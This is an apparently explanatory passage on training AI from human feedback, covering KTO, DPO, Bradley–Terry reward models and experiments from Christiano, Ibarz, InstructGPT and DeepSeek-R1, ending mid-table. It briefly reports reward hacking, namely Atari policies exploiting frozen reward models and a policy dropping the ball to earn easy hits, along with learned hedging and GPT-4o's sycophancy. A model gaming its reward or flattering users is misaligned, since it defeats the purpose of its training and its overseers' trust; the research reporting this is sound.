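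Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, first tried using +1 and −1 in place of learned rewards in a standard reinforcement-learning formula. Without any learned reward model, this did about as well as training on pairs of answers for all but the largest of the seven models they tested. It was also unstable and sensitive to its settings. They then designed a method for single verdicts called KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It starts with the quantity

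r = log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where x is the question, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a copy from before this training began. At the start r is 0, and it rises as the answer becomes more likely. For a 200-word answer, an r of 20 means that each word has become about 10% more likely on average.

The loss for each answer is

good answer: λ × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

bad answer: λ × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

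and training minimises its average over all the answers. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, β controls how quickly it does so, and λ is a weight that can differ between good and bad answers.

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model would now give. It measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, every answer starts with a loss of 0.5. If r for a good answer rises to 20 while z₀ stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.12. If z₀ also rises to 20, the loss is still 0.5. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes a good answer, because moving far from its starting point does not by itself lower the loss.

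Calculating z₀ exactly would require the model to keep generating new answers, which is slow. KTO estimates it by matching each question with the answer to a different question, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative result with zero. The estimate is crude, but removing z₀ lowered a model's score by 4.0 percentage points on a test of school mathematics and by 3.6 on a set of difficult reasoning problems.

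KTO's reference point resembles the comparison with current behaviour in COACH. The evaluator makes that comparison herself in COACH, but in KTO she only labels the answer, and the formula compares it with the model's current behaviour.

The S-shape of σ also limits how much any one verdict can change the model. With β = 0.1, an answer whose r is 60 above or below z₀ has about a hundredth of the influence of one at z₀. This protects the model from mislabelled answers, such as an accidental thumbs up on an answer it has learned to avoid. But a correct verdict that is hard to learn from also has little effect, so KTO can fail to learn unusual but important distinctions. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the S-shape with a straight line, the score on the reasoning problems fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

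The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. KTO borrows the reference point, but its default settings give good and bad answers equal weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best when the total weight of the good answers is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. They acknowledge that Kahneman and Tversky studied gambles for money, and that people almost certainly judge text differently.

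### How KTO compares with training on pairs

The usual alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It raises r for the answer the evaluator chose relative to r for the one she rejected. To compare the two methods on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair and labelled the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. One experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

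| Further training | School mathematics | Difficult reasoning | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 46.3% | 57.2% | 30.1% |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0% | 44.1% | 58.2% | 30.1% |
| KTO, both answers from each pair | 53.5% | 52.6% | 58.6% | 30.9% |
| KTO, one answer from each pair | 50.0% | 49.9% | 58.0% | 30.7% |

KTO did much better than DPO on mathematics and reasoning, even with half the data, and about the same on the other two tests. After supervised fine-tuning, the two methods performed similarly across models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO was better for the three Llama models, clearly so for two of them, but not for the older Pythia models. Models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

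The advantage was smaller in an experiment with human feedback from a public collection called OpenAssistant. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answers were better than reference answers. The DPO version won 60.0% of the time, and a KTO version trained on one answer per question won 63.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, so the two may be equally good, but the KTO version used 72% less data.

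These experiments come from the paper that introduced KTO. Their "bad" answers are the losers of paired comparisons, and a losing answer may still be perfectly good. If an evaluator slightly prefers one correct solution to another, KTO treats the second as bad. Training on real approval feedback would avoid this error but introduce the habits described above, such as praising too much or not responding. The experiments therefore show that an algorithm can learn without pairs, but not that approval ratings are as useful as the same number of comparisons.

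The case for KTO is stronger when the feedback already consists of verdicts on single answers, especially if one kind of verdict is much more common. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers, gave the remaining ones about 13 times the weight, and still did better than DPO with one Llama model. *MR-Align* (2025) cites KTO's tolerance of such imbalances and uses it to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better on pairs of answers compared by careful evaluators who agree with each other, because KTO may ignore some of the harder examples.

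They expect KTO to do better when evaluators contradict each other. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under DPO, the fully trained model multiplies its original odds of giving A instead of B by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, this is about 58. If the original model was 100 times more likely to give B than A, it will still give B more often after training, against the wishes of the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's updates move the model towards A, but the proof doesn't establish how far. DPO also moves the model towards A, but not always far enough to make A more likely than B.

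## What one verdict leaves out, and what comparisons add

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A thumbs up or thumbs down therefore carries at most one bit. It carries less when one answer is much more likely than the other, because the evaluator then usually gives the verdict that anyone would have predicted. If she approves a share p of all attempts, each verdict carries on average

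information = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

| Attempts approved | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | about 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | about 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | about 88 |

When she approves 1 attempt in 100, a "good" carries 6.6 bits of information, but the other 99 verdicts are "bad" and carry less than 0.02 bits each. Approval is therefore least informative early in training, when almost everything the system does is wrong.

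By the same measure, each action in a demonstration provides −log₂ of the probability that the policy gave it, which is the log loss of behaviour cloning expressed in bits. If a chatbot gives each of a writer's words a probability of a quarter, each word provides 2 bits and a 200-word answer provides 400, compared with at most 1 bit from a verdict on the same answer.

The gap widens as tasks get longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* includes a guess that o3, an older OpenAI model, wrote around a million tokens (words or parts of words) on each task that takes a person about an hour and a half. If the only feedback is whether the model succeeded, training yields less than one bit of information per million tokens.

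Reinforcement learning on language models has nevertheless kept succeeding. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this as a long-time puzzle for its author. It is probably partly because some bits are more useful than others. Many of the 400 bits in a written answer record incidental choices, such as "big" instead of "large", while a verdict concerns only whether the answer is good.

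A system also gets information from its own attempts. OpenAI reported using about 900 bits of human feedback to teach Hopper, a simulated robot, to do a backflip, with one bit for each choice between two video clips. In the same period, Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated movement. The system could learn from that movement what each torque did, so the evaluator only had to convey the goal.

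A single verdict on a long answer doesn't show which part went wrong. Suppose a chatbot solves a mathematical problem in ten steps and makes a mistake in the ninth. A thumbs down makes all ten steps less likely. The training algorithm can separate the first eight steps from the mistake only because those steps also appear in solutions that evaluators approve, and this takes many more attempts. A thumbs up also doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable solution from an elegant one.

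### Behaviour has to happen before anyone can judge it

A verdict can only reinforce something the system has done. Suppose an untrained Hopper does a backflip by accident once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who judges 900 attempts has about a 9% chance of seeing one. Otherwise she presses "bad" 900 times, and the verdicts contain no information about what she wants.

One way around this is shaping, which means rewarding partial successes. The evaluator might approve any jump at first, then only jumps that lean backwards, then only half-turns. But each time she raises the standard, the earlier verdicts still in the data become misleading.

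A comparison avoids this because the evaluator only has to decide which of two attempts is closer to a flip. Even if both are hopeless, she can pick the one that leans back a little further. Her choice is still correct an hour later, when neither attempt would impress her. The comparison can also provide a full bit of information, since either attempt may be the better one before she chooses.

Christiano and colleagues saw this advantage in the racing game Enduro. The game's score rewards overtaking, but random steering hardly ever leads to it, so a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm had little to learn from. Evaluators tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another one. The system trained on their choices did better than the standard algorithm trained on the real score.

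Even so, comparisons cannot supply behaviour the system never tries. If no attempt leans backwards, the evaluator has no such attempt to prefer. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rating-based and comparison-based methods both suffer when the system produces no good attempts.

### From choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every step, and a choice between two clips provides none. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, fills the gap. It is the formula that T-REX applies to ranked demonstrations, with Σ r₁ and Σ r₂ as the total rewards of the two clips:

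P(clip 1 chosen) = exp(Σ r₁) / (exp(Σ r₁) + exp(Σ r₂))

If the rewards add up to 2 and 1, then

P(clip 1 chosen) = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

Only the difference between the totals affects the result, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The Elo rating system in chess works the same way, predicting that a player rated about 174 points above her opponent will score 73% of the available points.

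The reward model is a network that takes in a step and returns a reward. Training adjusts it to make the evaluator's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

loss = − Σ log P(the clip that the evaluator chose)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the evaluator chooses the clip with a total of 2 and 1.31 if she chooses the other. Training raises the total of the chosen clip and lowers that of the rejected one. Unexpected choices change the totals more than expected ones. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, which pulls the totals together. If she presses "can't tell", the program discards the pair.

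A single choice doesn't show which moment of a clip led the evaluator to prefer it. But if evaluators repeatedly prefer clips in which Hopper spins backwards, the network can fit their choices best by giving a high reward to backward spin wherever it occurs. The network thus learns to assign a reward to every step from a few hundred judgements of whole clips.

Christiano and colleagues changed the formula slightly to allow for mistakes. The original predicts that an evaluator will almost never choose a much worse clip, so a single mistaken choice can produce a very large loss. They assumed instead that the evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. The probability of either choice then never falls below 5%, and the loss from one mistake cannot exceed 3.

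The formula also shows that some comparisons provide less than one bit. If an evaluator picks the better clip only 73% of the time, her choice provides about 0.16 bits of information about which one is better. *Elo-Evolve* (2026), which presents a method for training language models, reports tests with much harder choices. When two answers differed by one point in quality, the judgements favoured the better one 55.1% of the time, so each provided less than 0.01 bits. Scoring answers one at a time did even worse, producing scores that had almost no correlation with experts' judgements.

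### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues combined the reward model with reinforcement learning in a loop of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning trains it to earn a high reward from the current reward model.
2. A program cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds out of the resulting trajectories and shows an evaluator two at a time.
3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far.

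This arrangement saves people a lot of time. The 900 pairs of clips used for the backflip, at about a second and a half per clip, add up to 45 minutes of video. That is roughly 1% of Hopper's 70 hours of movement, and the reward model scored the rest.

The evaluator made most of the comparisons early in training. In the robot experiments, a quarter of them concerned an untrained policy, and the rate fell as training went on. To choose the pairs, the researchers trained three versions of the reward model on different samples of the data. The program ran all three on ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the evaluator those on which they disagreed most.

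The first tests used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid this function from the system and used it only to measure the system's performance. For comparison, they also trained some systems on the true reward and others on simulated choices that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated-robot tasks, training on 700 human choices worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, although the results were less stable. Training on 1,400 simulated choices worked slightly better on average than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. Human choices ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were clearly better, apparently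 because the instructions told evaluators to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

The evaluators had quite specific instructions. For Hopper, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and use its height to break a near tie. The robot tests therefore show that people can convey a known goal through comparisons, but provide less evidence about goals that nobody can put into words.

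The seven Atari games were harder, even with about 5,500 choices per game:

- In Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 simulated choices came close to training on the real score.
- In Seaquest and Q\*bert, simulated choices eventually did nearly as well as the real score but took longer. With human choices, the Q\*bert player never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
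- In Breakout and Space Invaders, simulated choices never matched the real score, although the players improved a lot.
- In Enduro, human choices beat the standard algorithm, while simulated ones gave poor results.

In most of the games, training with human choices worked as well as training with the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. It often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated choices. Possible reasons include mistakes, disagreements between evaluators working on the same game, and uneven working hours, which left some stages of training with few labels. Each result with human choices comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

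The researchers then taught three behaviours for which no reward function existed. Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 choices made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 choices. In Enduro, a car learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 choices, though changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made these choices themselves, so the results don't show how quickly someone new to the method could have taught a backflip.

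Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. The computing for an Atari game cost about $25, so they concluded that reducing the number of choices much further would save little money. That calculation holds for a game anyone can judge after five minutes' practice, but not for questions that only a doctor or a mathematician can answer.

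### An endless rally

Christiano and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. The most striking failure came when they collected all the choices at the start of training. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

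The reward model had learned only part of the goal. Early in training, the policy mostly missed the ball in Pong, so the reward model learned from clips that missing is bad but saw few examples of winning a point. Once the policy stopped missing, it reached situations that no evaluator had judged, where the reward model's scores were little more than guesses. Behaviour cloning fails in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues kept asking evaluators about clips from the latest policy, a remedy that resembles DAgger.

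Asking people to compare the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most worked worse in some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call their measure of disagreement a crude approximation. Ideally, the program would ask about the pair whose comparison was likely to teach it most.

On the robot tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips, and the researchers would have needed many more choices to get the same results from single frames. With very short clips, evaluators spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore used clips of about that length, and evaluators typically answered in 3 to 5 seconds.

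Another test replaced comparisons with scores. The reward model received the true total reward of each clip and learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a score contains more information than a choice. This was probably because total rewards varied enormously in size. Squared error gives most weight to the largest numbers, whereas a comparison only records which of two numbers is larger. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced all rewards to little more than plus or minus one, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

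This test can't show whether people find it easier to compare than to score, because a program supplied both the scores and the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues reported that, in their experience, people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they gave no measurements. An earlier study, *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), collected ratings from people online. Most participants thought the ranking produced by their pairwise choices reflected their preferences best. When they could use any numbers they liked, many struggled to settle on a scale, because they had to remember all their previous ratings. But participants had to compare every possible pair, which quickly becomes impractical, since 10 items make 45 pairs and 100 items make 4,950.

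### The better of two bad answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and it gives two answers that both recommend an overdose. The evaluator chooses the smaller overdose, and the reward model learns to score that answer higher. Her choice doesn't show that both answers are dangerous. White and colleagues describe the missing information as "A is better than B, but they're both bad!"

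No number of comparisons can determine where zero lies on the reward scale, because adding 10 to every answer's reward leaves every choice predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that researchers must therefore fix the zero point by convention or use the rewards only to rank answers. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the average was zero. A positive reward then means better than average, so a bad attempt can get one if most of the others are worse.

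This does less harm when good answers also appear in the data. If other comparisons rank a correct dose above an overdose, the reward model can learn to score the correct dose higher still. The problem arises when the system rarely or never produces a good answer. White and colleagues add that comparisons give a system no measure of how close it has come to what the user wants.

A comparison interface can offer evaluators more than two answers. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, let listeners choose one of two recordings or answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The basic Bradley–Terry formula can treat either of these last two answers only as a tie, so a training method would need an extra term to use the distinction between them. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) replaces the single choice with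 what it calls freeform preferences, because a choice between two options is ambiguous. If one robot clears the table faster and the other handles the plates more gently, a click doesn't show which difference the evaluator cared about.

Comparisons also leave out how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this can lead to the wrong choice of model. They imagine two models that differ on only two questions, with model A better on the first and model B better on the second. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the first question and the other about the second. Because their comparison data are identical, any algorithm must recommend the same model to both, and one of them gets the model she likes less.

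In one illustration, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, and model B improves the wording on two others. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each wording change 0.2, model A is much better.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't reliably measure how much better one answer is than another. It converts the probability of a choice into a difference in reward, and that probability depends on how obvious a difference is as well as how important it is. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would give both improvements about the same value. Most data sets also contain only one choice per pair, which is too few to estimate a probability.

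Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one answer with the other. No money changed hands. They collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs and trained models to match the amounts, minimising

Σ (r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − amount)²

In a simplified test, the participants also said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three questions. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO, which used only the choices.

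In full training, the two methods agreed with people's choices about equally often (51.6% for amounts, 51.1% for DPO). When pairs with larger amounts counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style. This is roughly what we would expect if using amounts shifted training from small improvements to large ones, though the gains are modest. The amounts still measure only the difference between two answers, so they don't show whether both answers are dangerous or both are good.

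### Ratings against comparisons

Ratings on a fixed scale can show that both answers are bad. Each rating can also carry more information than a comparison, up to 2.3 bits with five grades. White and colleagues trained simulated robots on ratings and on comparisons, both generated from the true reward. For a two-legged walker, ratings with five or six grades did better than comparisons. For a four-legged robot, ratings with two or three grades did better, but adding more grades reduced performance. In a separate test, people found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

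*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a newer method that uses ratings only for their order. It takes one attempt from each grade, ranks the attempts by the total reward that the reward model gives them, and trains the model to match the order of the grades. If an evaluator sorts 100 attempts into five equal grades, her ratings imply an order for 4,000 pairs. Judging each pair separately would take 4,000 comparisons, although a good algorithm could infer many of the results from fewer.

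With simulated feedback on six robot tasks, R4 matched or beat three methods based on comparisons. It learned faster than all of them on three tasks and reached a higher final reward on four. Each method received the same number of labels, which favoured comparisons, since a comparison covers two attempts and a rating only one. But R4 had its own way of choosing which attempts to show and when. When Kharyal and colleagues removed it, R4 did about as well on two of three tasks.

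The main difficulty people have with rating is keeping to one standard, and simulated ratings avoid it because a program applies the same standard every time. Kharyal and colleagues therefore also asked eight people to give 100 ratings each on one or both of two robot tasks. The participants chose how many grades to use, from 4 to 12, and often gave different grades to attempts with similar true rewards. Despite this inconsistency, R4 learned almost as well from their ratings as from simulated ones. But this part of the study compared R4 only with an older rating method, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have taught the robots better by comparing attempts.

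*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons and demonstrations, in ten simulated environments. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and no kind was best everywhere. Demonstrations did best in one of the robot tasks. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on either ratings or comparisons became noticeably less accurate. The feedback all came from programs that knew the true reward, and the added errors were random, whereas a tired or lenient person's errors are all in the same direction.

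Such reliance on simulation is common. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their inventors.

Most recent side-by-side tests of language models use another language model as the judge, and their results disagree. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, found that judge models scored answers more accurately when they saw two together than when they saw each alone. They were also up to 18 percentage points more accurate at identifying the preferred answer. The second answer apparently serves as a reference point.

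*Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) found a disadvantage of comparing answers. The researchers told judges to consider only how well an answer followed the user's request. When the worse answer was made more assertive, longer or more flattering, judges who had to choose between two answers changed their verdict more often than judges who scored each answer separately. The judges who compared answers were also reluctant to declare a tie between answers of equal quality, while separate scores often came out identical. A judge forced to choose between equally good answers has to rely on some other difference, and the most visible one may be a confident tone.

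Ties are a problem for comparisons in general. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) ranked finished language models and found that more data is needed to reach a stable ranking from comparisons when ties are common. Separate scores gave more reliable rankings overall but could underrate a strong model that made rare, serious mistakes.

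MENLO's judges saw two answers together and scored each one, so they could mark both as bad and still rank one above the other. People can do the same, but they have to give two scores instead of clicking once.

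## Using demonstrations and judgements together

People comparing a system's attempts can reward only the moves it makes, and a system that only copies demonstrations isn't trained to do better than its demonstrator. Training on both demonstrations and judgements can remove both limits. The system first learns from demonstrations to behave well enough for its attempts to be worth judging, and the judgements then let it improve on what it copied.

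*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gave two reasons for adding demonstrations to Christiano and colleagues' method. A system that starts with random moves sees little of a game, so its clips look much alike and an evaluator can't convey much by choosing between them. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

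### Nine Atari games

An expert game tester recorded between 12 and 84 minutes of play for each of nine games. Training then went as follows:

1. The policy trains to copy the tester.
2. It plays the game, and an evaluator compares 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from the results.
3. The reward model trains on these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. The policy plays another 50 million steps and learns from the reward model's scores. Meanwhile the evaluator compares up to 6,300 more pairs from its latest games, and the reward model trains on those too.

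The recordings stay in the training data throughout. One term in the loss pushes the estimated value of the tester's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin, so the tester's habits keep influencing the policy until training ends.

In one version, the demonstrations also trained the reward model. A program paired each of the system's first clips with a random clip from the tester's demonstrations and recorded the tester's as better. This produced 1,000 extra comparisons without further human work.

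In most experiments, the evaluator was a program with access to the real score. The table shows results with 6,800 of these simulated comparisons, and its last column also includes the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Tester's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
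| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues report that the combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made the policy much worse unless the demonstrations also trained the reward model.

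The demonstrations helped most in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero and Q\*bert. In the first two, points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, and the evaluator can only rate the clips as equal. In Q\*bert, a system with demonstrations did better after 1,100 comparisons than one without them did after 6,800. A single recorded game was often enough for a large improvement. The recordings also took little time to make. The tester's games of Montezuma's Revenge lasted about 20 minutes in all, while 6,800 comparisons take a person about nine hours.

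Ibarz and colleagues claim that their system reached superhuman play in two games, Pong and Enduro. The tester who demonstrated the games usually lost at Pong, and they describe the tester's Enduro play as relatively poor. In Enduro, the recordings of that play even held the system back. The system's average score in Breakout was also above the tester's best, but results there varied a lot between runs. In the other six games the tester scored much more than the system, about eleven times as much in Montezuma's Revenge. So judgements took the system past its demonstrator, but only where the demonstrator was weak.

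### Loopholes and wrong labels

Ibarz and colleagues also hired people with no experience of reinforcement learning to make the comparisons. In most games the system learned about as well from them as from the program. It learned better from them in Beam Rider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

One reason was that the evaluators tried to teach good habits instead of judging by the score. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the system hit the ball, so the system could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive.

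The evaluators also got between 5% and 10% of their labels wrong, judged by the game's real score. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors at these rates to the simulated comparisons, performance barely changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. That game has so few informative comparisons that the correct ones may not outweigh the errors.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could replace the evaluator. They took the reward models from their best runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new policies from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's scores rose while the real scores collapsed, because the policies had found loopholes in the reward model. This reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. In the original runs, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator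 kept judging clips from the latest policy, and those judgements corrected the reward model.

### Fine-tuning first, then comparisons

Language models now usually go through the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning on written answers followed by RLHF. The first step is useful because a pre-trained model predicts how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a request may not be an answer. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It returned three more requests for stories. Choosing the better of two such replies would teach the model little about storytelling.

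Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the sequence to posts on Reddit, a discussion site where many users add a short summary of their own post. They first fine-tuned language models on these summaries. Paid evaluators then made almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries, and a reward model trained on their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the policy to maximise

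R = r(x, y) − β × log (π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the policy in training, and π_SFT is the model trained only on demonstrations. The second term penalizes the policy for making a summary much more likely than π_SFT does. In one of the final policies, β was 0.05 and the logarithm averaged 18, so the average penalty was 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference in reward of that size between two summaries corresponds to evaluators choosing the better one 71% of the time.

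The penalty gives the demonstrations a second use by keeping the policy close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to judge. Stiennon and colleagues tested progressively weaker penalties. The summaries improved at first, but with more training against the same reward model, evaluators liked them less even as the predicted reward rose.

Evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with comparisons and a suitable penalty, to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger but trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons did even better, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, evaluators still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

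Evaluators also marked summaries from 1 to 7:

| Author of the summary | Share with full marks |
|---|---|
| Reddit users | 23% |
| 6.7-billion model, demonstrations only | 20% |
| 6.7-billion model, demonstrations and comparisons | 45% |

The model that only copied was about as good as the people it copied, as one would expect from behaviour cloning. The other model, trained with comparisons, was much better than those people.

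But the experiment doesn't establish that comparisons are a better use of an evaluator's time. The demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had written under their posts, while trained evaluators spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required similar effort on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered too expensive.

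### InstructGPT

OpenAI then used the sequence for general requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the result, InstructGPT, which came out of three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 trained on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A reward model trained on the resulting pairs, between 6 and 36 for each prompt.
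3. Reinforcement learning trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores and a penalty like the one for summaries.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For the first version, contractors also had to write prompts, because few people were sending instructions to a model that didn't follow them.

Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 had learned only from pre-training, whereas the smaller model had also learned from demonstrations and rankings, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

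The largest model trained on demonstrations alone did better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples, so demonstrations were useful by themselves. But evaluators preferred InstructGPT, which was also trained on human judgements, to the demonstration-only model 73.4% of the time. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. InstructGPT had also received much more human feedback than the demonstration-only model, which may explain some of its advantage.

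The extra training took little computing. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3, and reinforcement learning took 1.6%. The extra training also made the model worse at some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by continuing to train on ordinary text during the third step.

InstructGPT also learned habits that its evaluators had rewarded too readily. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because the contractors followed instructions to reward humility.

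Comparisons between answers don't determine what a score of zero means, so both OpenAI teams used demonstrations to set it. They shifted the reward so that human-written answers scored zero on average. A positive score then means that an answer is better than a typical demonstration, which is informative only if the demonstrations are good.

### Answers a machine can check

By 2025, neither the demonstrations nor the judgements had to come directly from people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation of why it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, describes how the company trained ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model on ideal answers written by people "or existing models". It then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's written rules, and whether users liked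 it. The relative weights of these signals shaped the model's behaviour, and OpenAI called choosing the right set of signals a difficult question.

For problems with a definite answer, a program can supply the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, with no supervised fine-tuning at all. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the reward was

reward = correct answer + correct format

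For a mathematical problem, the program compared the final answer with a known solution. For a programming task, it ran the code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit those models.

The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the algorithm calculated how much better each was than the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

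Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and all have the right format. Each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore only works with a model that already succeeds sometimes.

DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, before this training and 77.9% afterwards. It also wrote much longer solutions and went back to check its steps more often, although this training included no demonstrations of how to do so.

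People's demonstrations had still contributed. DeepSeek's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits this material with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

Despite its success at mathematics, R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the version it released as a product, R1, DeepSeek brought demonstrations and judgements back:

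| Training so far | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Users' preferences (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: checkable problems only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
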